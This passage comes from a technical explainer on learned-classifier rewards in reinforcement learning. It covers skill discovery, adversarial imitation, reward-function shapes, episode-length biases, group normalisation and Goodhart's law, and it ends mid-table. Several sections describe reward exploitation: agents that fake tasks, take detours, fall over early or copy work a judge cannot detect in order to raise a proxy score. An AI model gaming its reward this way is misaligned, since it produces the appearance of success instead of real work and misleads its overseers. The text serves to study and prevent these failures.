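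*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) infers the skill z from the state s in which the agent stops. In one experiment, an agent with 30 skills moved around a grid, and after each step the environment pushed it in a random direction with probability 0.2. The reward was log P(z | s) + log 30, which is 0 when the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 1/30, as chance would, and about 3.4 when it gives a probability of 1. After training, different skills ended in different small regions of the grid. The average reward is roughly the logarithm of the number of skills that can be told apart by their final states. If the 30 skills formed ten groups of three, and the skills within each group ended in the same place, each skill would have a probability of 1/3 and a reward of log 10, or about 2.3.

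Eysenbach and colleagues score every state instead of only the last one, and always draw the skills with equal probability. Gregor and colleagues' method can also learn which skills to draw, and it more often draws those that already get high rewards. When Eysenbach and colleagues tested that method on a simulated running robot, it soon drew only a few skills. Eysenbach and colleagues' method learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over, without any task reward. Falling over gets as much reward as running if the discriminator recognises it equally well.

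The differences between skills can also be trivial, as Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one skill parks a robot arm at one point and another parks it one millimetre to the right. If the state records the position exactly, the ideal discriminator assigns probability 1 to the correct skill in both cases. Each skill then earns log 2, which is the most that two skills can earn, even if they are as different as running forwards and running backwards.

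The remedy is an extra reward for random actions. If the randomness spreads the arm's position around each parking point with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, the ideal score at either point drops to 0.505. The points would have to be about 10 millimetres apart for the score to reach 0.9. The extra reward therefore pushes skills apart in whatever quantities the state records, which may not be the useful ones. On several benchmark tasks, one of the learned skills solved the task, but the task reward is needed to identify that skill.

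### Rewarding an agent for passing as human

Paul Christiano, a co-author of Finn and colleagues' paper who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), asked whether imitation could make a capable AI system behave well. Suppose a human makes good decisions, a discriminator compares the agent's behaviour with the human's, and the agent's reward is high when the discriminator cannot tell them apart. If the agent succeeds completely, it behaves as well as the human does. *Against mimicry*, an essay from Christiano's blog hosted on the website Arbital, says this is attractive for safety because the agent never does anything its user wouldn't do. The conclusion requires a discriminator that detects every difference that matters and an agent able to do what the human does. For each requirement, Christiano gives an example where it fails.

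For the discriminator, he imagines an agent that has to draw a picture. The human would draw an original one, but the agent copies an existing picture and makes a few changes. The agent needs to find only one picture to copy, while a judge may have to search through all existing pictures to detect the copy, so even a judge that is more capable than the agent in general can miss it. If the discriminator cannot distinguish copies from originals, a policy that only copies gets a score of 1/2, just as a perfect imitation would. A discriminator with unlimited time and a library of every picture would score the copies near 0, so the problem here is a real judge's limited ability to detect copies, and the formula is correct.

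Seeing how the agent made the picture, for example which images it looked at, would help a judge who evaluates the picture's quality. A discriminator that estimates whether a picture came from the agent cannot be given this information, because any record of the agent's internal computations would reveal that the picture was the agent's, however original it was.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this asymmetry of information seems to be a major issue, and that it is for him the strongest argument that alignment needs transparency, meaning a way to inspect how a system arrived at its output. He also finds the case against imitation quite strong, since it holds even on the generous assumption that the human is smarter than the agent. He thinks the most likely way forward is direct supervision, in which the human evaluates the behaviour itself. The event being scored would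 then be that the human approves of the behaviour, rather than that a human produced it, and the problem of the labeller who can't see the gripper would return. Christiano also raises the copied picture as an objection to direct supervision, but there transparency is available as a remedy. Shah adds that the problem may not need solving at all if AI systems stop relying on optimising a reward.

### When the agent cannot do what the human does

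*Against mimicry* illustrates the second requirement with a human who stacks blocks. In 95% of attempts the human succeeds in about three seconds, and in the rest the pile collapses. A robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in ten seconds, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the human. Everyone wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the human never does that, so an ideal discriminator scores it 0. If the robot always fails, the failures score 0.05/(0.05 + 1), or about 0.048. V falls steadily as the robot fails more often, from 0 when it always stacks slowly to −0.20 when it always fails, so the robot imitates the human best by never completing the task.

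Finn and colleagues describe the same tendency as an advantage. A model too limited to reproduce all of the data can spread its probability over everything, including behaviour that never occurs in the data, or concentrate it on the parts it reproduces well. Adversarial training favours concentrating, which gives less varied but more realistic results. This helps if the part the model can reproduce is good robot movements, but does harm if it is collapsing towers.

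Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a less extreme case. In a video game, a human player sometimes collects a star, which the agent cannot learn to do. The discriminator may learn to classify any player who collects a star as human. An agent trained against that discriminator could spend its time trying to collect stars and finish with few points, even if it could score as highly as the human by other means.

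Christiano proposes that the human adapt too. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the human must always complete the task but otherwise tries to look like the agent, while the agent tries to look like the human. The discriminator guesses which is which. In the video game, the human stops collecting stars, so the discriminator has to learn another rule. In the block example, the human would slow down and take ten seconds to stack, so a robot that also stacked slowly would get 0.5 instead of 0.

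The scheme needs a discriminator that can distinguish success from failure, since otherwise the agent could match the human in appearance and still fail. The human also has to understand how the discriminator identifies them, through trial and error or explanations of its judgements. Even then, the agent learns only what it and the human can both do in ways the discriminator can't tell apart, which may be much less than either can do alone. If the human can only walk and the agent can only crawl, the agent doesn't learn to move at all.

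### An agent that is better than the expert

Now suppose the robot stacks the blocks better than the human, taking two seconds and never failing. A success classifier given the finished tower scores it 1. A skill discriminator also scores it 1 if no other skill produces such towers, but it would do the same for a skill that reliably knocks them over. An origin discriminator given the robot's stacking time scores it 0, because the human never stacks that fast.

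If the origin discriminator's only input is the result, a collapsed tower scores higher than a standing one. The human's tower stands in 95% of attempts and the robot's in all of them, so a standing tower scores 0.95/1.95, or 0.49. A collapsed tower can only have come from the human, so it scores 1. The robot would earn more reward by occasionally knocking over a tower, and the two scores become equal only when it fails as often as the human, in one attempt out of 20. This incentive is weak, however, because V exceeds its minimum by only 0.035 for the robot that never fails, compared with 1.39 for a robot whose speed always identifies it. How much an agent loses by surpassing the expert therefore depends largely on the discriminator's input.

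*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* draws the same conclusion about an imitation algorithm from 2004, which never performs better than the expert and reproduces every quirk that its classifier can measure. Sometimes the designer wants this, as with Damani and colleagues' preference for human-like repairs. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue against several claims that training systems to imitate humans could lead to human extinction. Keeping an agent close to human behaviour rules out both the improvements and the disasters that a human would never bring about.

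An origin discriminator cannot tell whether the expert avoids a behaviour x because it is terrible or has never managed anything so good. In both cases p(x) = 0, so the ideal score is 0 wherever the policy does x. Information about quality has to come from elsewhere, such as the tests that Damani and colleagues combine with their discriminator's score. Christiano suggests improving the expert instead, by letting the human demonstrator work with AI assistants, so that the behaviour to be copied exceeds what a human can do alone. He suspects this could make full use of whatever abilities AI systems have, but calls it a big open question.

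## How the probability is turned into a reward

The usual functions for turning a score D into a reward all rise with D (or at least never fall), so they rank any two states in the same order. They can still rank two episodes differently, and in some tasks the choice of function determines whether the agent ever finishes.

The table lists the common choices for a discriminator with a base rate of 0.5. Logarithms are natural, and the clipped version replaces negative values with zero.

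| Reward per step | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | D = 0.99 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0 to 1 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.01 | never positive |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | never negative |
| logit | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 | any number |
| D − base rate | −0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.49 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| D − base rate, clipped | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0 to 0.5 |

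The logit is the sum of log D and −log(1 − D). Raising D from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.10 to log D but 2.30 to −log(1 − D). An agent therefore gains most from improving its worst steps when the reward is log D, and from raising scores that are already high when the reward is −log(1 − D).

### What the sum over an episode measures

If the scores are correct probabilities, the sum of D is the expected number of positive steps. Ten steps that each score 0.8 contain eight positive steps on average, even if the outcomes depend on one another, because expected values add. Discounting gives earlier steps more weight in this count. Subtracting the base rate from each score makes the undiscounted sum the number of positive steps expected beyond those in a random sample of the same size from the training data.

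The sum of log D is the logarithm of the product of the scores. For ten steps with a score of 0.9, the product is 0.35. This is the probability that all ten steps are successes only if the steps are independent given what the discriminator observes. Suppose a robot has put a book on the shelf, and ten images in a row leave the same 10% chance that the gripper is still holding the book up. Either all ten steps are successes or none is, so the probability that all ten are successes is 0.9, but the sum of log D counts the same uncertainty ten times and gives log 0.35.

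The sum of D and the sum of log D can rank episodes differently. An episode with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher sum of D than one with 0.4 and 0.4 (1.0 against 0.8), but a lower sum of log D (−2.41 against −1.83). A single step with a score of 0.001 adds −6.9 to the sum of log D, about as much as 66 steps with a score of 0.9. The sum of log D therefore gives the worst step a lot of weight, while a minimum would give it all the weight.

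If the reward is −log(1 − D), the sum over steps is minus the logarithm of the probability that no step is positive, again only if the steps are independent. A single high score can make up most of this sum. One step with a score of 0.999 gives a reward of 6.9, about the same as ten steps with a score of 0.5, so the agent can get a large reward from one step to which the discriminator wrongly gives a score close to 1.

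The logit of an ideal origin discriminator is log(p/q), where p is the expert's density and q is the policy's. Its sum over an episode measures how much more likely the expert is than the policy to produce those steps, treating each step as an independent draw. In the mug example, the improved policy used the handle in 60% of attempts and the rim in 40%, while the expert used them in 90% and 10%. The logits are log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41 for the handle and log(0.1/0.4) = −1.39 for the rim, which average −0.31 over the policy's attempts.

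With an ideal discriminator, the mean logit over the policy's own behaviour is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between policy and expert. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative, so the mean logit is zero for a perfect imitation and negative for every other policy. The sign matters when the agent can end the episode early.

### The bound on mutual information

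For a skill discriminator, the usual reward is log q(y|τ) − log p(y), where y is the label drawn for the episode, p(y) is its base rate, τ is the trajectory, and q(y|τ) is the discriminator's probability for that label. Gregor and colleagues use 30 equally likely skills, so their reward is log P(z|s) + log 30.

Its average is a lower bound on the mutual information between label and trajectory, which measures how much observing the trajectory reduces uncertainty about the label. If p(y|τ) is the true probability of the label, the mutual information is

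I(y;τ) = E[log p(y|τ) − log p(y)]

Replacing the true probability with the discriminator's estimate gives

E[log q(y|τ) − log p(y)] = I(y;τ) − E[log p(y|τ) − log q(y|τ)]

The last term is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it cannot be negative, and the left side cannot exceed I(y;τ). Li and colleagues call this the Barber–Agakov bound, after a 2003 paper. The last term is also the amount by which the discriminator's expected cross-entropy exceeds its minimum, so training the discriminator tightens the bound. Training the policy raises the bound.

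Suppose there are two equally likely skills, and given any trajectory, the likelier skill has a true probability of 0.9. The mutual information is then 0.37. A discriminator that outputs 0.9 for the likelier skill gives an average reward of 0.37, but one that outputs 0.99 gives 0.22, and one that outputs 0.999 gives almost zero. Overconfidence lowers the average reward even though all three discriminators favor the same skill on each trajectory.

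The bound applies to one score per trajectory, averaged over many episodes. An agent that receives this reward at every step, as in Eysenbach and colleagues' method, can accumulate far more than the information in the label, because the sum counts the same information repeatedly. With two equally likely skills, the label carries log 2, or about 0.69. If the discriminator is always certain of the correct skill, the agent earns 0.69 at each step and 69 over 100 steps.

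### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

An agent can also raise its return by changing how long the episode lasts. A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 provides no information, but it gives a reward of +0.69 per step under −log(1 − D), −0.69 under log D, and 0 under the logit. At γ = 0.99, the return under −log(1 − D) is about 69 for an endless episode and about 6.6 for one that ends after ten steps, so if completing the task ends the episode, the agent gets a higher return by never completing it.

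Under log D the signs are reversed, so the endless episode earns −69 and the short one −6.6. The agent does best to end the episode as soon as possible, by success or by failure. Under the logit both episodes earn 0. Using D itself has the same effect as −log(1 − D), because 0.5 per step adds up to 50 for the endless episode and 4.8 for the short one.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced the problem to how the software handles the end of an episode. The agent enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves, and the program implicitly assigns that state a reward of zero. Zero is lower than every other reward if the others are all positive, and higher if they are all negative.

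Their example has three states, s₁, s₂ and a goal. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal. Another policy goes from s₁ to s₂, back to s₁, to s₂ again, and then to the goal. Half of each policy's steps go from s₁ to s₂, so the ideal discriminator scores that step 0.5. The step from s₂ to the goal is half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the other policy's, so it scores 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. The step back to s₁ scores 0 because the expert never takes it.

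Under −log(1 − D), these scores become rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. (Kostrikov and colleagues print the first two as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms; the base does not affect the comparison.) At γ = 0.99 the returns are

- direct path: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- path with the detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44

The detour earns more even though the discriminator correctly classifies the step back as a move the expert never makes. With these scores, the direct path earns more only if γ is below about 0.73. Retraining the discriminator doesn't remove the incentive to take the detour. Once the policy copies the expert exactly, both of the expert's moves score 0.5 and the direct path earns 1.38, but the detour would earn 2.05 if the step back still earns 0.

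In other tasks the same bias helps. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward, and its episode ends if it gets into a bad pose. Kostrikov and colleagues trained it with −log(1 − D) and an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, so the robot got a constant reward for staying upright and no information from the expert. It still reached a task reward of around 1,000 per episode, about a third of the expert's, and did better than behavioural cloning. A good result on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything useful.

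### Learning a reward for the end of the episode

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to let the discriminator score the absorbing state too. They add one more number to the description of each state, which is 1 after the episode has ended and 0 before, and set all the other numbers to 0 in the absorbing state. Expert episodes and policy episodes both include this state, so the discriminator can learn whether ending the episode is something the expert does. The return at the last step T becomes

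R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(absorbing) + γ² r(absorbing) + …

With the discriminator stuck at 0.5, the absorbing state now gives a reward of 0.69 per step forever. An episode that ends after ten steps gives 6.6 before the end and 62.7 after it. The total reward of 69.3 is the same as for an endless episode, so there is no longer an incentive to delay. The infinite sum of rewards in the absorbing state equals γ r(absorbing)/(1 − γ), but Kostrikov and colleagues found that training with this formula was much less stable than letting the algorithm estimate the value step by step.

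They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and no special treatment of the end of an episode, the agent failed completely, while the full method learned quickly. The full method also changes the reinforcement learning algorithm, so this comparison alone doesn't establish the cause, but the failure matches the prediction.

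They also examined the logit, which the earlier method adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses as its reward. At the start of training, the discriminator can easily distinguish an untrained policy from the expert, so nearly every step has a negative logit. If the discriminator gives every step a probability of 0.1, each step's reward is about −2.2, and the agent can get a higher total by ending the episode early. In tasks where survival is part of the goal, agents often did this instead of imitating the expert. Learning a reward for the absorbing state, which follows the end of an episode, addressed the problem.

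### Neutral rewards

In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) use "survival bias" for the tendency to prolong episodes and "termination bias" for the tendency to cut them short. They propose the logit as a neutral reward, meaning one that can be positive or negative, and argue that it removes the need to learn a reward for the absorbing state.

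Their argument starts with a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for each of the expert's actions and 0 for any other. Just before the last step, the agent can either finish and receive R, or alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. Alternating gives R at every second step, for a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²). This is at least R if γ² + γ ≥ 1, which means γ must be about 0.618 or more. At γ = 0.99, the return from alternating is almost 50 times the return from finishing.

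If a wrong action earns −R instead of nothing, alternating is worth −R/(1 + γ), or about −0.5R, and finishing is always better. Ending the episode early with a wrong action is also worse, because the last step then earns −R instead of R. Both conclusions assume a perfect discriminator, which gives a reward of R for every correct action. A real discriminator gives negative logits to many reasonable actions early in training, and an ideal one gives a negative average logit to any policy that is not yet a perfect imitation.

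Jena and colleagues tested the idea in five small grid worlds. In two of them, reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. In the others the agent can also end it by failing: by opening the wrong one of four doors, by opening a blue door before a red one, or by stepping into lava. The experiments used 1,000 expert episodes and three random seeds, with 20 test episodes for each seed. These are the success rates:

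| Reward | Goal only | Key and door | Four doors | Red, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log 0.5 at every step | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| learned reward for absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| logit | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The third row uses a constant penalty and no discriminator. The agent learned to reach the goal in the first world every time, because that was the only way to stop the penalty. Kostrikov and colleagues' method did worst where any of four doors ended the episode. Jena and colleagues had predicted this, since the absorbing state looks the same after success and failure, so the discriminator cannot use it to tell them apart. But they tested their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, so the results don't measure the original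 method's performance. The logit's advantage over log D is also uncertain in places, because 97% and 93% are about 58 and 56 successes out of 60.

A year later, the logit did much worse on another set of tasks. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight functions of D on six simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. On a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance, −log(1 − D) scored at least 0.91 on every task, and D, its square and its square root did about as well. The logit scored 1.1 on HalfCheetah (a running robot) and 0.91 on Reacher (an arm), but only 0.32 on BipedalWalker and about 0 on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Log D followed the same pattern.

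The difference between the tasks suggests why. In HalfCheetah and Reacher, every episode runs to its time limit whatever the agent does, so adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which policy is best. In the other four tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls, so the agent can avoid further negative rewards by falling. The reward log D is always negative, and the logit is mostly negative at first. Positive rewards encourage the robot to stay upright, which the task also requires.

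Wang and Li conclude that survival bias may be less widespread than people imagined. But these tasks reward survival, so they can't show whether a positive reward would stop an agent from finishing a task that has an end. The sign of the reward doesn't fully explain the results either. With another reinforcement learning algorithm, TD3, the logit worked very well on BipedalWalker. And e^D failed on Ant, although it always gives a positive reward of at least 1 per step. Wang and Li suspect that early in training it gives too much reward for behaviour unlike the expert's.

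The designer has to know how episodes can end. If the agent can only end an episode by succeeding, a negative reward at each step encourages it to succeed sooner. If it can only end one by failing, a positive reward encourages it to avoid failure. If both are possible, a constant bonus or penalty per step can be harmful, and the discriminator's scores for individual steps have to outweigh it. Zhu and Wang avoid the problem by collecting logits from a fixed number of snapshots in every attempt. But changing the reward function did not help by itself. A configuration that replaced −log(1 − D) with the logit, along with several other changes, still succeeded in only 26.2% of tests. Success rose to 68.8% in a run with a much higher learning rate for the policy.

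### Linear rewards for a noisy discriminator

The choice of function also determines how the discriminator's errors affect the reward. Li and colleagues write the discriminator's output as p + δ, where p is the true probability of the label and δ is the error. For small errors, a Taylor expansion gives

log(p + δ) ≈ log p + δ/p − δ²/(2p²)

If positive and negative errors cancel on average, the middle term disappears and the expected reward is too low by about Var(δ)/(2p²). A linear reward, the score minus the base rate, q(y|τ) − p(y), has no such bias, because the average of p + δ is p. Li and colleagues show that for equally likely labels, the linear reward corresponds to a measure of dependence between label and trajectory based on the χ² divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

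Suppose the error is +0.004 or −0.004 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.000016. At p = 1/2, the formula gives a bias of −0.000032, which is negligible. At p = 1/128, the true probability when there are 128 skills and the trajectory reveals nothing, it gives −0.13, which is 4,096 times as large. (The exact value is −0.15.) The log reward is therefore too low on average for skills that the agent has barely begun to distinguish, and the bias shrinks as they become easier to recognise. That could discourage exploration early in training, when it is most needed.

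Li and colleagues also argue that the log reward has a much higher variance at small p. Much of that difference is only a matter of scale, since multiplying any reward by 128 would raise its variance 16,384-fold without changing which policy is best. It is fairer to compare each reward's noise with its signal. If the true probability doubles from 1/128 to 1/64, the linear reward rises by 0.0078, about twice its typical error of 0.004. The log reward rises by 0.69, about 1.2 times its typical error of 0.57. The linear reward still does better, but its advantage is much smaller than the difference in variance.

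They then clip the linear reward:

r = max(q(y|τ) − p(y), 0)

The reason given for clipping is that a trajectory produced by a label should usually make that label more likely, so a probability below the base rate is probably an error. But clipping reintroduces a bias, this time upwards. At p = 1/128 with errors of ±0.004, the correct reward is 0, but the clipped reward averages 0.002. The agent therefore gets a small bonus where the discriminator is unsure, which may encourage exploration.

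Li and colleagues compared this reward with a clipped log reward and with a simple reward of 1 for a correct classification. They ran each experiment with three random seeds, on three tasks:

- **Digit recognition.** The agent moves a window of 4 × 4 pixels over a cluttered image of 60 × 60 pixels, and a classifier names the digit from what the window has shown.
- **Skill discovery.** The agent explores the four-room world with 128 possible labels and 20 steps per episode. At most 103 skills are distinguishable.
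- **Object counting.** A humanoid robot circles a table and decides when it has seen enough to count objects, some of which are hidden behind larger ones.

The clipped linear reward gave the best results and the fastest learning of the three rewards on every task. The difference was greatest in skill discovery, as expected from the argument about small p. With the clipped log reward, the agent mainly explored the first room, while with the clipped linear reward it learned to reach all the states. The clipped linear reward did almost as well as DISDAIN, which adds a bonus for disagreement among several discriminators. The measure of success in skill discovery was derived from the average log reward, so training on the linear reward produced a higher log reward than training on the log reward did.

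But much of that result came from clipping. Without it, the linear reward produced about 23 fewer skills, whereas clipping the log reward changed the number by only about 1.5. The bias argument alone supports the unclipped version, so the experiments are better evidence for the clipped linear reward than for the explanation of why it works.

The explanation also holds only if the errors are symmetric around zero. Li and colleagues checked this only on digit recognition. They compared the discriminator's outputs during training with those of a discriminator from a finished training run, using 1,000 test images. The average difference was close to zero and the distribution was nearly symmetric, except at the very beginning of training. They assume the same holds for the other tasks.

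It cannot hold for large errors at small p. When p is 1/128, the discriminator's estimate can be too low by at most 0.008, but it can be too high by 0.99. Errors can also all have the same sign. Suppose a skill always ends in a state that no other skill reaches, so p = 1, but an untrained discriminator still outputs 1/128. The error is −0.99 each time, and the linear reward is 0 instead of 0.99. This is likely early in training, the period for which Li and colleagues designed their reward.

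Some of Li and colleagues' evidence comes from what they call "reward hacking" experiments, in which they replaced the discriminator in training with a fixed one from a finished model. Elsewhere, the term usually refers to reward exploitation, where an agent gains reward through the reward function's errors. With the fixed discriminator, all three rewards performed similarly on digit recognition. With the usual discriminator, the clipped linear reward lost the least performance. This supports the view that its advantage comes from handling noise, but it doesn't show whether an agent would exploit the discriminator.

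### Normalising rewards within a group

Language-model training often removes the level and the scale of the reward altogether. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the program converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Zhu and Wang do the same with the summed logits of a robot's attempts at one task.

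Adding a constant to every reward in the group does not change the advantages, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes them only through ε. For a single score per response, D and D minus the base rate are therefore equivalent. If the reward is the logit, correcting for the base rate adds the same constant to every logit and temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, so neither has any effect beyond that of ε. If the reward is a sum over steps, a constant added at each step cancels only when all episodes in the group have the same length.

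The shape of the function still matters. For three responses with scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, using D as the reward gives advantages of −1.39, 0.49 and 0.91, so training makes the second response more likely. Using the logit gives advantages of −1.21, −0.04 and 1.24, so training makes the second response slightly less likely.

Normalisation also discards the overall level of the discriminator's scores. A group with scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 gets the same advantages as one with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Small differences are amplified too. If noise gives four equally good responses scores between 0.500 and 0.506, their advantages are as large as if the scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. In one of Zhu and Wang's control runs, the reward was random noise, and the success rate during training still peaked at 42%. They cite this as a reason not to treat a temporary peak as evidence of imitation.

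*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) examined this problem in the method from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. In that method, a small student model learns from a larger teacher's written responses. A critic learns to rate the teacher's response above the student's. Its rating can be any real number, like a logit, and GRPO uses these ratings to compare the student's responses with one another.

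The critic is not trained for that second use. Its loss for each student response is −log σ(t − r), where t is the critic's rating of the teacher's response, r is its rating of the student's, and σ is the sigmoid. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a given average student rating, this loss is lowest when all the student's responses receive the same rating. For example, if the critic rates the teacher's response 2 points above each of two student responses, the average loss is 0.127. If the gaps are 1 point and 3 points instead, the average loss rises to 0.181. A critic can therefore get better at recognising the teacher while its ratings of the student's responses become too similar to rank those responses reliably.

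In a full training run with the original method, about 8.5% of groups had a spread below 15% of the spread across all ratings, and this share hardly changed during the run. Sampling twice as many responses per prompt barely reduced it in a test with another student model. Cui and colleagues made two changes. The first adds a penalty to the critic's loss that pulls each group's sorted ratings towards the spacing of a normal distribution. The second standardises the ratings before the usual normalisation and raises their absolute values to the power 1.5 while keeping their signs, so that 0.5 becomes 0.35 and 2 becomes 2.83. This preserves the order but widens the larger gaps.

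With both changes, the share of groups with a small spread stayed below 2%, and each of those groups contained eight identical responses. When Cui and colleagues added 10% noise, the critic's first choice stayed the same in 91% of groups, compared with 80% before. A 3-billion-parameter student, trained on GPT-5 responses, won 45.3% of comparisons with reference answers on the main test, up from 25.1%. Another language model judged these comparisons, and human evaluations showed the same trend.

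Each change was less effective alone. After one round of adversarial training, the 3-billion-parameter student scored an average of 48.4 with the original method, 47.5 with the penalty alone, and 50.2 with both changes. The penalty also has a drawback in principle, because it encourages the critic to separate even equally good responses. A ranking that survives added noise can still be wrong, so the improvement in the student's responses is better evidence that the critic's distinctions were useful.

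## How a policy exploits the classifier's errors, and what retraining changes

Training a policy on a classifier's output is a search for behaviour that scores highly. A failure misclassified as a success gets the same reward as a real success, so the search finds both. The earlier policy that visited only the ten failures among 100 calibrated states was an extreme case. How often a policy ends up exploiting the classifier's errors depends on how extensively it searches.

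Suppose 5% of the outcomes a robot can produce are successes, which the classifier scores 0.9. Another 1% are failures that it wrongly scores 0.99, and the remaining 94% are failures that it scores close to 0. With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier labels 99% of outcomes correctly. A program then draws N outcomes at random and keeps the one with the highest score. The kept outcome is a success if the draw contains at least one success and no wrongly scored failure, which has a probability of 0.99ᴺ − 0.94ᴺ.

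| Outcomes drawn | Result is a success | Result is a wrongly scored failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 35 | 59% | 30% |
| 100 | 36% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Reinforcement learning changes the policy gradually instead of drawing from a fixed pool. But further training has an effect similar to increasing N, because it concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring outcomes. The 99% accuracy applies to randomly drawn outcomes, which a trained policy no longer produces.

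### Goodhart's law and when to stop

The rise and fall in the table is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Karwowski and colleagues explain it geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They represent each policy by its occupancy measure, which gives the discounted frequency of each state and action under that policy. The return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for its state and action, so any reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of occupancy measures. The frequencies can't be negative and must be consistent with the environment's dynamics, so the achievable occupancy measures fill a solid with flat faces.

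Let θ be the angle between the direction of the true reward and that of the proxy, which here is the classifier's score. Inside the solid, training can move straight in the proxy's direction, and the true return rises as long as θ is below 90°. When training reaches a face, it has to slide along that face, and its new direction can be more than 90° from the true reward's. If it is, the true return falls while the proxy still rises.

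In a single decision, an agent can do nothing, do the task or fake it. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and the classifier's scores are 0, 0.8 and 1. The agent starts by choosing each option a third of the time. Training that follows the steepest increase in average score first makes doing nothing less likely and both other options more likely, until the agent does the task 44% of the time and fakes it 56% of the time. After that, the agent can raise the score only by faking more often. The success rate rises from 33% to 44% and then falls to 0, while the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.91 and then to 1.

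The geometry also gives a rule for stopping early. Let φ be the angle between the direction training is moving and the proxy's direction. The angle between the movement and the true reward is at most φ + θ, so the true return cannot fall while φ is at most 90° − θ, and training should stop as soon as φ exceeds that limit. In the example θ is 71°, so the limit is 19°. Once the agent can only swap real work for faking, φ jumps from 0° to 79°, and training stops under the rule at the best point, with a success rate of 44%.

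The rule needs only an upper bound on θ. Because it is safe for every true reward within that angle of the proxy, it often stops training too soon for the actual one. The bound is also hard to obtain, because a test on old data weights errors by how often each state occurs there, while the angle gives a state that never occurred in the test about as much weight as a common one. Practical training algorithms also don't follow the steepest path exactly. The result is therefore more useful as an explanation of why a good proxy can fail late in training than as a procedure for large networks.

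### Policies that fool success classifiers

Singh and colleagues describe how a policy reaches states unlike those in the classifier's training data, where the classifier wrongly outputs "success". They write that a fixed classifier is safe only if its examples of failure cover the entire state space. In their 2019 experiments on a real robot, policies trained with a fixed classifier as the reward failed every trial of three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf.

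An earlier method called VICE (variational inverse control with events) needs only examples of success from the user, and it labels the states the policy visits as negatives. The classifier and the policy train in alternation, as in adversarial imitation. If the policy finds a state that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, that state soon appears among the negatives and its score drops, so nobody has to predict such exploits in advance.

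The main cost is that the program also labels the policy's real successes as failures. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy states, and a share w of the policy's states are successes that look just like the examples. An ideal classifier then gives a success a score of

1/(1 + w)

An ideal classifier gives a success a score of 1 while the policy always fails, 0.67 when half of the policy's states are successes, and 0.5 when all of them are. A failure that resembles none of the examples scores 0 in all three cases. The classifier therefore still ranks successes above failures, although the difference shrinks as the policy improves.

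Once the policy often succeeds, a real classifier can separate its successes from the user's examples only by irrelevant details, such as the lighting in the photographs. Xu and Denil (2019) argue in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* that this is why imitation discriminators overfit late in training and give low rewards for everything the policy does. More examples of success make such details harder to exploit, which may be why VICE needed so many. Singh and colleagues put the usual number at around 50,000 for tasks with images, and the policy also needed millions of steps of experience.

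### Asking a person about the highest scores

Singh and colleagues' own remedy is to ask a person about a few of the states the policy visits. At fixed intervals, the program takes the highest-scoring state visited since the last question and asks the user whether it is a success. They also tried the standard rule in active learning, which is to ask about the cases where the classifier is least certain, and it did not work well. A policy gains from false positives, which are among the states with high scores. The many failures with low scores do little harm.

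They also combined the questions with a version of VICE that can learn from old experience. The user's negative answers add nothing here, because all the policy's states already count as negatives. States the user confirms as successes are added to the examples of success, so the classifier now trains on the policy's own successes as both positives and negatives. Each method started from 80 examples of success per task, and the percentages below come from ten trials each.

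| Task | Fixed classifier | Policy's states as negatives | Questions only | Both | Questions asked |
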